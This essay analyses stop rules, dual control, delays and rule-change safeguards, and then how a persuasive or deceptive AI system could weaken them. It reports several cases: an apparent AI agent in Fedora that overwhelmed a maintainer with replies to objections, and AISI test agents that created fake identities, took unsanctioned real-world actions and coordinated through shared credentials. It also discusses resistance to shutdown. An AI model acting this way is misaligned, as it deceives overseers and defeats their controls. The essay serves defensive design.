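The offshore rules also make stopping work easier than resuming it. Anyone told to stop must do so immediately, without first checking whether the warning is correct. Work can resume only when the person with final authority over the facility determines that there is no imminent danger, and someone must record the decision in writing.

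A short calculation shows when an unverified warning is enough. Let S be the cost of stopping unnecessarily, H the harm that stopping would prevent, and q the chance that the warning is correct. Stopping is worthwhile on average if qH is greater than (1 − q)S, or

q > S / (S + H).

If holding the €480,000 payment for a day costs €500, q needs to be only about 0.1%. An anonymous telephone call could easily justify a q that high. Releasing the payment needs much better evidence, because a mistake could cost the whole €480,000.

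One person should be able to stop a payment based on an unverified message, but starting, restarting or increasing one should require two people and a delay. The offshore rules let one person decide whether to restart. That may be reasonable on a rig, where that person can inspect the danger, but a payment office would again be relying on messages.

### False stop messages

If anyone can stop an action, an attacker can too. Polish trains stop when they receive a particular radio signal. Super Punch's *The “cyberattack” on Poland's railway "doesn't seem to have involved any cyber at all"* (2023) quotes a *Wired* report that the system does not encrypt or authenticate the signal, and that someone could send it with as little as $30 of equipment.

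In August 2023, false radio signals stopped more than 20 trains near Szczecin at about 11:30 p.m., and traffic resumed at around 2 a.m., according to CFTS's *Unauthorized interference in railway operations causing train stoppages increases in Poland*. Radio Poland's *False emergency signals stop trains across Poland* (2023) reports that such signals stopped or delayed nearly 100 trains in at least four regions over the weekend. Brussels Signal's *Polish rail traffic disrupted by rogue radio signal with Russian national anthem* (2023) reports that the Szczecin incident did not endanger passengers and that two men had been detained. The method was not new, as Zubrzycka-Wasil's *Crisis Management System on Rail Networks in Poland* mentions disruption from unauthorised stop signals between 2020 and 2023.

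There is a good case for train drivers obeying a stop signal without checking it, because a delay is much better than a collision. But losses add up if an attacker can repeat the signal. An office that loses €500 from each false stop would lose €125,000 if it had one every day for 250 working days. The company's limit on losses has to include the total from repeated false stops. Staff may also start ignoring warnings, including real ones.

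False stops can also help someone commit fraud. A criminal might use one to make a company freeze payments to a supplier, then pose as the supplier's angry finance director and ask for an emergency payment to a different account. A stop should therefore never entitle anyone to use the emergency exception.

Stopping can itself be dangerous. A false message might lead a nurse to switch off a ventilator, an engineer to cut power to a town, or a security team to shut down its defences during an attack. If stopping wrongly would do ten times as much harm as failing to stop, then stopping is justified only when the warning is more than about 91% likely to be correct, and an unverified message rarely is.

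Requiring two people isn't always safe either, since a second person may take too long to reach. NIST advises organisations to consider this risk when public or environmental safety needs an immediate response. Its earlier wording, reproduced in Tenable's *AC 3(2)*, did not require dual authorisation in those cases. The newer advice seems better, because someone could exploit a blanket exemption by inventing a danger to the public.

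One reply is to define stopping as moving to a safe state. The offshore rules make the person in charge responsible for stopping work in an orderly and safe manner, which may mean securing equipment before leaving it. A hospital could require staff to have another means of breathing support ready before they switch off a ventilator. But some activities, such as flying an aircraft, have no safe state that can be reached quickly.

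An organisation can also let one person's stop last for an hour and require a second person to extend it. This limits the damage from each false stop, but a real danger may last longer than an hour, and the second person may be asleep. If the second person doesn't respond within the hour, the system should stay stopped or resume, whichever would be less dangerous if it turned out to be a mistake.

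Authenticating stop messages would prevent strangers from triggering a stop, but it would also mean ignoring a bystander who sees the danger first. A power company might accept that risk for an order to disconnect a town, but a factory should not require a password at the emergency-stop button. Limiting the number of unverified stops could also block a genuine one, because an attacker could use up the allowance before a real emergency.

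### Changing the rules

A criminal who can't get past a rule may try to have someone change it. Suppose the bank holds payments for T hours, a change to the hold takes D hours to come into force, and the new hold would be T′ hours. The shortest time in which a criminal could get a payment out is the smaller of

T and D + T′.

If the bank holds payments for 72 hours but lets an administrator abolish the hold after one hour, the hold protects the company for only one hour. Since a rule change could reduce the hold to zero (T′ = 0), the delay before a change takes effect (D) has to be at least as long as the original hold (T). The same applies to the list of approvers, which gives little protection if one deceived administrator can add names to it.

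AWS offers a way to prevent this. An administrator sets up a team of approvers and decides how many must agree. Once the team is active, nobody can change its members, change the number required or delete the team without the team's approval, according to AWS's *Administrator tasks for Multi-party approval*. AWS calls such teams "self-protecting". The initial list still needs checking, because no team exists yet to approve it. A rule like this can also lock a company out. If three of five approvers must agree and three have left, the remaining two can't appoint replacements, which is another reason to test regularly whether approvers respond.

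The cryptocurrency platform Beanstalk let its token holders vote on changes to its code. *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (2025) explains that the platform's emergency procedure allowed a two-thirds vote to put a proposal into effect immediately once 24 hours had passed. In April 2022 an attacker waited out the 24 hours, then borrowed $1 billion through a flash loan, a loan taken out and repaid within a single transaction. This gave the attacker about 80% of the votes, enough to pass the proposal and take the platform's assets. *The Vulnerable Nature of Decentralized Governance in DeFi* (2023) puts the stolen collateral at just over $182 million.

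The delay came before the vote, so it gave nobody time to react to the result. Anyone who looked at the proposal beforehand would have seen a supposed donation to Ukraine. A delay on rule changes should start after approval, when people know the change will happen unless they object. Maker, another cryptocurrency platform, introduced a 24-hour delay on governance changes in February 2020, two weeks after researchers warned that an attacker could take control of it, according to *The Decentralized Financial Crisis* (2020).

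Approval of a rule change, like approval of a payment, has to cover the exact details. *SoK* (2024), a survey of attacks on organisations that token holders run by voting, describes a 2023 attack on the cryptocurrency service Tornado Cash. The attacker copied an earlier proposal that voters had accepted, added a self-destruct function and won approval. The attacker then destroyed the approved code and put malicious code in its place. An office takes a similar risk if a manager approves "an update to the approver list" and somebody fills in the names afterwards.

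A change to the rules should need active approval from people other than its proposer, and silence shouldn't count as consent. At Synthetify, a platform whose voters had been inactive for months, an attacker submitted more than 20 meaningless proposals over two months to see whether anyone would notice, and nobody else voted on them. The attacker then passed a proposal containing hidden code to withdraw the funds, even though voting stayed open for seven days.

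Tightening a rule can be quicker. One person should be able to suspend an approver whose key may have been stolen, since this is a form of stopping. But a criminal might use that power against the approvers most likely to refuse, so a suspension should never reduce the number of approvals a payment needs.

A supplier's bank details determine who receives every later payment, yet a change to them is easy to mistake for a routine update. The offshore rules require operators to review changes to equipment, procedures and staff before making them, but exempt replacing a component with one that has the same capabilities. An accounts clerk might see a new account number as a similar replacement, because the supplier and the amount owed are unchanged. If a company pays a supplier €60,000 a month and would take three months to notice a fraud, it should protect the account number as carefully as a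 €180,000 payment.

### What a control is worth

Controls cost time and money, so a company has to decide which requests justify them. Suppose one request in 10,000 is fraudulent, each successful fraud costs $2 million, and a control stops 80% of frauds. The control then prevents an average loss of

1/10,000 × $2,000,000 × 0.8 = $160

per request. It is worth having if it costs less than $160 per request, including staff time and the harm from delaying genuine requests. If a one-day hold costs one genuine requester in ten $2,000, that alone comes to about $200 per request. A quick callback might be worthwhile where the hold is not.

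The value also depends on how much of the money the company could get back. With the same fraud rate and the same control, the most it should pay per request is:

| Size of request | Nothing recoverable | Half recoverable | 90% recoverable |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $1.60 | $0.80 | $0.16 |
| $200,000 | $16 | $8 | $1.60 |
| $2 million | $160 | $80 | $16 |
| $20 million | $1,600 | $800 | $160 |

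A $40 check is worthwhile when more than $500,000 is at stake if the company can recover nothing, or more than $1 million if it can recover half. If a $2 million loss would bankrupt the company, it should be willing to pay more than $160 for a check, because the average loss understates the harm of bankruptcy.

The fraud rate varies with the kind of request. If one in 30 payments to new or changed accounts is fraudulent, as in the earlier payment-office example, the same control is worth about $530 even for a $20,000 payment. A company should therefore set a much lower threshold for these payments than for payments to accounts it has used for years.

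The fraud rate also changes when criminals learn the rules. If a company checks only requests above $500,000, criminals can ask for $490,000. Suppose this raises the fraud rate just below the threshold to one in 1,000. Checking a $490,000 request would then be worth $392, nearly ten times what the check costs, so exempting it would be a mistake.

The FBI's notice gives some evidence that criminals respond to opportunity. The FBI attributes the increase in fake emergency data requests to criminals advertising the method and selling access to stolen accounts. In August 2023, one criminal was teaching the method for $100.

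A control that deters fraud can come to look unnecessary. If criminals give up and the fraud rate falls to one in 100,000, the calculated value of the control for a $2 million request is $16. Someone may then propose abolishing the $40 check, and the frauds could return. The calculation should use the fraud rate the company would expect without the control, although the company can only estimate that rate.

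If the company checked a random tenth of the requests below the threshold, criminals could not choose an amount that was certain to escape review. At $40 a check, this would add an average of $4 per request. Most frauds below the threshold would go unchecked, so the company would still need a cap on its total payments.

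## What changes when the sender is a persuasive or deceptive AI system

A BEC criminal is usually a stranger who needs the payment to go through before anyone becomes suspicious. An AI system may work for its overseers every day, answer their questions and write the reports they rely on. Even if it has no use for money, it can press for an approval that it needs to finish its task.

| | BEC criminal | AI system | Control that weakens most |
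|---|---|---|---|
| Approvers it can reach | Usually a few at each company | Everyone it can send messages to, all at once | Dual control |
| How long it can keep trying | Days or weeks, until someone notices | As long as the company uses it | Mandatory delay |
| What it knows about approvers | What is online or in a stolen mailbox | Possibly years of messages and past decisions | Role separation |
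| Whether approvers depend on it for facts | Seldom, since they can ask a colleague or the real supplier | Often | All three |

One advantage for overseers is that a company can choose which people and systems its own software may contact, whereas it can't control whom a criminal writes to.

### Talking to every approver

An AI system can keep conversations with five approvers consistent, and be ready when any of them calls back, far more easily than a human criminal can. This weakens dual control most where any two people from a large pool can approve. Delays also protect less if the system can write to the people who are supposed to notice a problem during the wait. Role separation holds up better, because a warehouse worker who has to count machine parts still sees an empty shelf, whatever the system has told the purchasing department.

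How much the system gains from each conversation depends on how persuasive it is. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In three of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a human or an AI system that argued for it, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

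The strongest human opponents were 56 competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved opinions by 4.6 points more than that. The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters, who could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. After coaching, the debaters still moved opinions by 4.1 points less than the AI did.

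In the fourth experiment, professional fundraisers and Claude Opus 4.6 each tried to persuade people to give part of a real £1 bonus to charity. The fundraisers raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and Claude raised it by about 21 pence.

AI systems were weaker persuaders only two years earlier. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), spoken conversations with that model shifted opinions 65% as much as conversations with humans did. The tests differ too much to measure a trend, but a risk assessment based on the 2024 result would now be badly out of date.

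Hackenburg and colleagues trace the AI's advantage to the amount of information it can supply. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters.

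Checking 37 claims at two minutes each would take an approver 74 minutes, for a conversation that typically lasted 14. Few would do it, and people are poor at sensing when checking is needed. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' feeling that their partner had lied or made things up.

Checking every claim might not be enough, because an approver who confirms that each one is true may not notice which facts are missing. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that the training and instructions that made AI systems more persuasive also made them less accurate. But in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a newer chatbot still persuaded people even though 95.7% of its claims passed the accuracy threshold.

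These experiments measured opinions about public policy among people who had agreed to chat with a stranger. Participants in the 2026 experiments weren't told whether their partner was human. An approver, by contrast, usually knows that the request comes from an AI system, has a professional duty to be careful, and may know the subject well. The AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among participants who knew more about the issue (5.4 points versus 7.0). *Toward Meaningful Transparency* also found that telling people that a chatbot intends to persuade them reduced its effect. A company would have to display that warning itself, because a deceptive system can't be relied on to supply it.

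A company could also limit how much its AI system may write to an approver. This is a message-independent control, because the limit applies equally to honest and dishonest arguments. It would be easy to impose, but it would not replace a second approver, because the system would still be about as persuasive as a coached champion debater.

### Does the persuasion wear off during a delay?

Persuasion can outlast a one-day hold, which makes the hold much less useful. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues questioned some participants again a month after they had talked to GPT-4o, and found that between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained. The 2026 experiments included a follow-up five to ten months after the conversation. By then, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level too small to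 detect.

These experiments did not measure the effect after a day or a weekend, so how much remains after a typical hold has to be estimated. If the effect fades at a constant rate over the first month, about 88% of it is left after four days. The true figure is probably lower, because the effect seems to fade fastest at the beginning. At a constant rate, practically nothing would be left after ten months, but about 14% remained.

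Some persuasive effects disappear over time. In OpenAI's 2024 test, the effect of AI conversations on people's hypothetical party preferences was 0.8% a week later. In the 2026 charity experiment, people who received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later showed no detectable effect from the earlier conversation. But a company can hardly delay every decision for months, and an AI system in daily use could try to persuade people again before the delay ended.

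The delay therefore has to rely on people who have not talked to the system. If the system can reach them too, a longer delay gives it more time to persuade them.

### Answering every objection

Questioning an AI system before agreeing, as a careful approver would, can make matters worse because the system may respond with more persuasion. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a study in which 72 Boston Consulting Group employees used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts, many of which questioned GPT-4's suggestions. As the consultants pushed harder, the model defended its original answer more forcefully, first with more supporting figures and later with apologies, flattery and a wider range of arguments.

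GPT-4 dates from 2023, and a newer model may admit mistakes more often. If it doesn't, the approver is in a weaker position than the consultants were, because the AI systems in the 2026 experiments, all newer than GPT-4, were more persuasive than both competitive debaters and professional fundraisers. The study of consultants recorded the model's replies to challenges, but not how often those replies changed a decision.

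At least one case has been reported from real work. In May 2026 Adam Williamson, who works on quality assurance for the Linux operating system Fedora, found that an apparent AI agent had been using a contributor's account to close bug reports and submit code. LWN's *AI agent runs amok in Fedora and elsewhere* (2026) reports Williamson's view that machine-written replies to objections about incorrect code "eventually overwhelmed the maintainer into merging the fix". It's FOSS's *An AI Agent Infiltrated Fedora's Bug Tracker and Wreaked Havoc* adds that bad code got into Fedora's installer. The contributor said that someone had stolen his credentials and that he was not involved.

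The Fedora maintainer objected, but the agent gave a plausible answer each time, and the maintainer spent longer reading the answers than the agent spent writing them. A human fraudster also argues back, but has limited time and must choose which victims are worth the effort.

Dual control is much weaker if an AI system can resubmit a refused request until both approvers are too tired to keep refusing. A refusal has to be final unless somebody brings new evidence from a source other than the system. Approvers should also use other sources to answer their own questions. An engineer who doubts a change to a program can run the tests on a separate computer, which takes longer than asking the system but doesn't give it another chance to persuade.

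### Knowing the people who approve

An AI assistant that drafts an office's emails may have more information about its approvers than any criminal could, and it might use that information to tailor its arguments to them. Evidence on whether tailoring makes arguments more persuasive is mixed. Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025 that, across several methods, giving a model personal information about its audience added only about 0.4 points to its effect. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) notes that findings conflict, and cites one study in which messages matched to a person's psychological profile worked significantly better.

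Knowing the procedures is probably more dangerous than knowing the personalities. Jérôme Kerviel got past the controls at Société Générale partly because he had worked in one of the departments that checked him. An AI assistant that has handled an office's paperwork for a year could know what each person looks at and what they usually accept without question. Role separation is then less effective, because it relies on each person applying a check the requester hasn't prepared for.

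An AI system with information about which approvers are lenient benefits if it can choose between them, so approvers should be chosen at random or by someone else. If the system has people's holiday dates, it could time a request so that nobody reads the notices during the delay. Counting only the hours when the notified people are at work toward the delay removes that advantage.

### When overseers get their facts from the system

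An overseer who doubts an AI system's account of its own work may have nobody to check it with, whereas a clerk who doubts an email from the "chief executive" can telephone the real one.

*Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) analyses human oversight as cybersecurity specialists would analyse a computer system, by mapping how information flows. In its diagram, the overseer receives operating data from the AI system and has support software that helps to interpret what is happening. The software works from the same data, so although the overseer appears to have two sources, a false reading from the AI system could make both wrong.

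This dependence weakens all three controls. If two approvers read the same AI-written summary, they share a weakness, as Medidata's managers did. If the notice sent during a delay repeats that summary, its recipients learn nothing new. A convincing enough false summary could then let almost every harmful action get through a 24-hour hold. Role separation fails as it did at Société Générale, where control staff kept asking the trader for explanations.

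In the diagram by Ditz and colleagues, users can also report problems directly to the overseer, without going through the AI system. A customer who complains that a refund never arrived plays the same role as the supplier who complains about an unpaid invoice. Such complaints tend to come late, and users may not recognise subtle faults, but the AI system can't rewrite complaints that reach the overseer by a separate route.

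Approvers' dependence on the AI system for facts seems the most serious of the four differences in the table. A company can shrink the pool of approvers, make refusals final and choose approvers at random without knowing anything about the request. But approvers need evidence to judge the request itself, and getting it without relying on the AI system may mean repeating some of the work they hoped to delegate.

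### What eight experts expect

In *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control*, Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026) asked eight researchers to assess five invented scenarios at AI companies. In one, an AI system persuades an engineer to accept code with a security flaw. In another, it persuades a chief executive to relax safety standards. The eight researchers estimated how much more likely the harmful decision would be if the person had access to a scheming AI system instead of an honest one. On average, they estimated an increase of roughly 20 to 30 percentage points.

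The experts disagreed widely. For the engineer, one expert thought the increase would be under 5 points and several thought it would be over 30. The expert with the low estimate assumed that monitoring software would catch the flaw anyway, while one with a high estimate expected engineers to trust an assistant that is usually reliable. Almost every scenario was ranked most dangerous by one expert and least dangerous by another.

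With only eight respondents, the average is an informed guess. The experts disagreed partly because they assumed different safeguards existed, so they were not all answering the same question. Levy and colleagues recommend stating these assumptions next time and letting participants discuss them before they settle on a figure.

The guess is still useful for seeing how such an increase would affect a two-person rule. Earlier examples assumed that a false request fools each approver 20% of the time. The table adds 25 percentage points to that rate, the middle of the experts' range.

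| Who must approve | Each fooled 20% of the time | Each fooled 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 20% | 45% |
| Two named people who fail independently | 4% | 20% |
| Two named people, with half of each one's risk shared | 11% | 28% |
| Any two of five, with refusals ignored | 26% | 74% |

Two independent approvers who face the persuasive system do about as well as one approver did before. The pool of five does worst, failing about three times in four. The 20% figure for two independent people is optimistic if the same AI system talks to both, because an argument that works on one may well work on the other. A limit on what any approval can release would not change, however persuasive the system became.

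### Invented people who endorse a request

In July 2026, an AI agent tried to get malicious code accepted into a real open-source project, where anyone can propose changes. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agent created false online identities and used them to press one of the maintainers who decide which changes to accept. One identity proposed the code and another endorsed it, as Levy and colleagues describe, but the maintainer refused.

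The UK institute was measuring how well seven AI models could solve a cybersecurity challenge on simulated networks, not testing persuasion. Its staff later found that the models had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

The conditions were unusually permissive. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules, but agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed.

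AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. It saw a small number of events under very specific conditions, and can't yet say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. It is also unsure when the agent understood that its actions were real, and how far the agent believed it was in a fictional test.

Experts drew different conclusions in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute said "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks", and worries more about people who deliberately give agents dangerous tools. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thinks the behaviour should be taken extremely seriously because it has appeared in several companies' models despite strong commercial reasons to remove it. Both can be right, because the test invited hacking but inventing colleagues was not part of the task. AISI has since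 built a version of the test with a simulated internet, and Levy and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra showed a similar tendency to deceive.

The second identity is the detail that matters for a two-person rule, because one agent controlled both of the accounts that supported the code. A project that accepted code after endorsements from any two registered accounts would have had no protection, since Douceur's result on false identities means that the agent could have kept creating them. The maintainer's decision mattered because the project gave that power to particular people.

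An invented endorsement can do harm even when it doesn't count as a vote. In the studies of second checkers, some people checked less carefully once they believed a reliable colleague had already checked. A maintainer who sees a favourable review from a stranger may also check less carefully. It would be safer to hide comments from unlisted accounts until the maintainer has decided.

Refusals also need to apply to the request, not only to the account that made it, because blocking one account does not stop an agent from trying again with another. AISI reports that the agent considered returning under a new identity after someone publicly challenged its code. One agent also left accounts and materials online that agents in later runs found and used.

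The unsanctioned behaviour ran from 25 to 28 July, and the institute discovered it on the 28th through general security monitoring. A 24-hour delay that relied on the institute's own staff could have expired before they knew anything was wrong. People outside the institute helped stop the attack, including a member of the public who was suspicious of the code and opened it in an isolated environment. But AISI says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases, because it depended on someone being vigilant.

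### AI systems as second reviewers

If people tire and can be persuaded, an obvious remedy is to have another AI system review the first one's work. Walsh reports that the researchers who studied the consultants recommend this. A second system can read everything and doesn't tire, but it helps only if it detects the first one's mistakes.

Different AI models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. The more accurate the models were, the more their errors coincided, even when different companies had built them.

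In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. They had nine models judge other models' answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for those models' actual accuracy. Such a judge would be most lenient towards the systems whose faults it shares.

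Later studies measured what the overlap does to a panel. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge whether one statement followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. If *k* judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, the panel is worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. The nine models had a φ of 0.39, so they were worth about 2.2 votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth only about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, while independent judges of the same quality would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

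Panels of ten people were equivalent to four to six independent votes on the same material. These figures suggest that two human reviewers are usually more independent of each other than two AI reviewers, although people also share misconceptions.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, published in October 2026, reported a similar result. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority often outvoted the models that were right.

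Buying the second reviewer from another company seems a sensible precaution, but it may achieve little. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested how often two models accept the same false claim. For two equally accurate reviewers that each accept a share *p* of false claims, with a correlation of ρ between their errors, the rate at which both accept one is

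p² + ρp(1 − p).

Suppose each reviewer accepts 20% of false claims. When one method was used to read the judgements of 15 models from their internal activity, the average correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. In the formula, that difference lowers the rate at which both reviewers accept a false claim from 9.8% to 8.2%. Halving each reviewer's error rate to 10%, with the correlation still at 0.36, would lower it from 9.8% to 4.2%. In the actual tests, mixing families lowered the rate from 9.8% to 8.9% with that method but raised it from 8.4% to 8.9% with another.

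Gorbett and colleagues also offer a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They ask both reviewers about a claim and its opposite, such as whether 61 is larger than 72 and whether it is smaller. If both reviewers accept both claims, they must share an error. The check misses cases where both confidently accept the false claim and reject the true one, so passing it doesn't prove the reviewers are right.

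All of these studies measured ordinary mistakes. A deceptive AI system could choose claims that a reviewer is likely to accept, and it would have a good idea which ones to choose if the reviewer were a copy of itself. Separate systems may also coordinate. Scientific American reports that OpenAI's agents shared credentials and assignments through an internal software system for weeks, and resumed by another method after the company shut the first one down. If an organisation assigned request, approval and recording to three such agents, they could work together despite their separate roles.

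An AI reviewer is still useful if it can block an action but its approval doesn't count towards the two approvals the action needs. Any bad action it misses because of shared errors is then one the human approvers would have had to catch anyway. Its verdict, like any first checker's, should stay hidden from the human approvers until they have made their own decisions.

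## Applying these controls to decisions about AI systems

AI companies and lawmakers already use versions of these controls, but most of those versions guard against thieves and careless users, not against an AI system that misleads its overseers.

### Access to model weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model on other computers, without the developer's safeguards or monitoring. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes dual control over access to its weights in a May 2025 report on its ASL-3 safeguards. An employee who needs the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's authorisation at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically.

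The safeguards are meant to reduce the chance that one hijacked account exposes the weights. Among dishonest employees, they cover only "basic" insiders, who have no access to the systems that process the weights, and not "sophisticated" ones, who have such access or can request it. The standard therefore does not cover dishonesty by the people who can use the two-person procedure.

Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. This message-independent control works because the weights are so large. As a hypothetical example, if the weights took up two terabytes and only 10 gigabytes an hour could leave, copying them out would take more than eight days, even for a thief with two genuine approvals. Anthropic described its actual limits as preliminary and expected to lower them over time.

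Anthropic's announcement lists two-party authorisation among more than 100 security controls. Outside experts audit the controls and stage attacks on them, but Anthropic does not report how often the second person refuses a request or how many false requests that person would catch. Anthropic also planned to reduce the exceptions and bypasses to its controls.

Foreign governments are harder to defend against. According to an unofficial copy on learn-anthropic.pages.dev, version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy cites a report on protecting model weights by RAND, an American research institute. RAND considered robust protection against states "currently not possible" and thought it would require help from national security agencies. This version of the policy separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry.

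### Authors who cannot approve their own changes

Software teams commonly prevent people from approving their own changes, a simple form of role separation. Anthropic's 2025 report describes additional reviews for some changes to the code repositories that contain its model weights and security systems. Programmers must also sign their changes cryptographically, and designated teams own the critical parts.

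Claude helps review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files, including minor updates to changes that reviewers have already approved. This saves time, but the attacker who took over Tornado Cash did so by replacing code after voters had approved it. If Claude also wrote the update, it may miss the same problems when reviewing it that it missed when writing it, so Claude should be able to send an update back but not approve it.

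A similar rule can protect the documents that AI agents rely on. *ContextNest* (Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues, 2026) describes a purchasing agent that approves a supplier under an old risk policy because the search system returned an archived version. The paper's software gives editors and reviewers separate roles and lets agents use only published documents. In a test with outdated versions mixed in, 97% of the answers it produced were good enough, compared with 90% to 93% for an ordinary keyword search. The test measured whether agents received the current policy, but not whether separate roles would stop someone from publishing a harmful one.

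### Two people to confirm a face match

Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires dual control for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in street-camera footage to a watchlist. An organisation that uses such a system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. According to the European Commission's examples, remote identification doesn't include unlocking a phone or identifying people who step in front of a camera at a stadium entrance.

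The two-person requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. Police and border agencies have obvious uses for these systems, so the exceptions could remove much of the protection.

Recital 73 of the Act, an explanatory passage reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, also allows the two people to come from the same organisation, and one of them may be the person operating the system. It suggests that automatic records of the two verifications could be enough. Under Article 12 (reproduced on ai-act-law.eu), the logs must identify the people involved. But, as with the Sydney nurses' double-checks, a name in a log doesn't show that the second person checked independently.

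The rule covers only the match, so if someone has put an innocent woman on the watchlist, two careful people can correctly confirm that the camera has found her without checking whether she belongs on the list.

Nobody can measure the rule's effect yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that amendments now in force postpone many of the duties for high-risk systems, which would have applied from August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the group that includes remote biometric identification.

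### Microsoft's draft rule on shutdown

Article 14 also requires that overseers of high-risk systems can interrupt them with a "stop" button or similar control. A developer might try to train its models to cooperate when they are stopped. In September 2026, Microsoft published a 37-page draft code of conduct for its own models (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026). According to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026), a model would never resist correction or shutdown under the draft, and any breach of the code would count as a failure.

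IT-Online's *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (2026) adds that a model could not expand its own goals, and that any AI system it delegated work to would have to accept at least the same limits and obey shutdown instructions. Microsoft opened the draft to comments for six weeks and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027, so there are no results to judge yet.

These rules describe how a model should behave, and they work only if training succeeds. They can't stop a model that has learned to resist shutdown. The draft also refers to shutdown by *authorised* people. If the model has to judge who is authorised, it faces the same difficulty as the clerk with the chief executive's email. A company that can cut off a model's access to its computers doesn't need the model to recognise anyone or to cooperate.

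### A request to widen an agent's permissions

Companies that use AI agents must also decide what each agent may do, and revise that decision as the agent improves. Suppose the clerk's company has an agent that matches invoices with orders and drafts payments. It can read the supplier file but can't edit it. The agent's operators receive a four-page request, in the name of the head of accounts, to let the agent update suppliers' bank details. The stated reasons are that staff take two days over each change and that the company paid 14 suppliers late last quarter. The request also includes answers to the obvious objections and a proposal for a trial.

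The request may well be reasonable, but granting it would let the agent both choose an account number and draft a payment to it, which role separation is supposed to prevent. A criminal who fooled the agent with a doctored invoice could then get a payment as far as the approvers without fooling anyone else.

The message should therefore have no effect by itself. Only the head of accounts may make the request, by logging in to the system that controls permissions and stating exactly what the agent could change, how often and until what date. The agent may tell her that it lacks a permission, but it can't submit the request, choose the approvers or write to them about it.

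The approvers are a security engineer and an internal auditor, neither of whom reports to the head of accounts. They decide separately. The engineer works out the worst thing the agent could do with the permission and tries some forged requests on a copy of the supplier file. The auditor checks the bank's payment records and calls a few suppliers to find out whether the company needs to grant the permission. If only three of the 14 late payments involved new bank details, the argument for granting it is much weaker than it looked. The auditor might also notice that the agent could draft the changes for a clerk to confirm by telephone, which would save time without the new permission.

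The agent may not supply the evidence, which rules out its summary of its own record, test cases it chose, and its answers to the approvers' questions. Another copy of the same model may not supply these either. The approvers may use activity logs if the database writes them and the agent can't alter them. All this might take each approver a day, which seems reasonable when control over the bank details of 600 suppliers is at stake.

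Once both have approved, the permission system notifies, by telephone or post, the finance director, the clerk who currently makes the changes and the company's outside accountant. The notice should say plainly that the agent will be able to change where the company sends its money, rather than use a phrase like "streamlined supplier maintenance". At least one recipient should have no dealings with the agent and read nothing it writes.

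The wait lasts 24 working hours, or three ordinary working days, and starts when the notices go out. An administrator who took no part in the decision then applies the permission, and the database accepts only the terms that the approvers saw. Either approver, or anyone notified, can cancel the change during the wait or withdraw the permission later. The database enforces a withdrawal immediately, whatever the agent does. Restoring the permission requires repeating the whole procedure.

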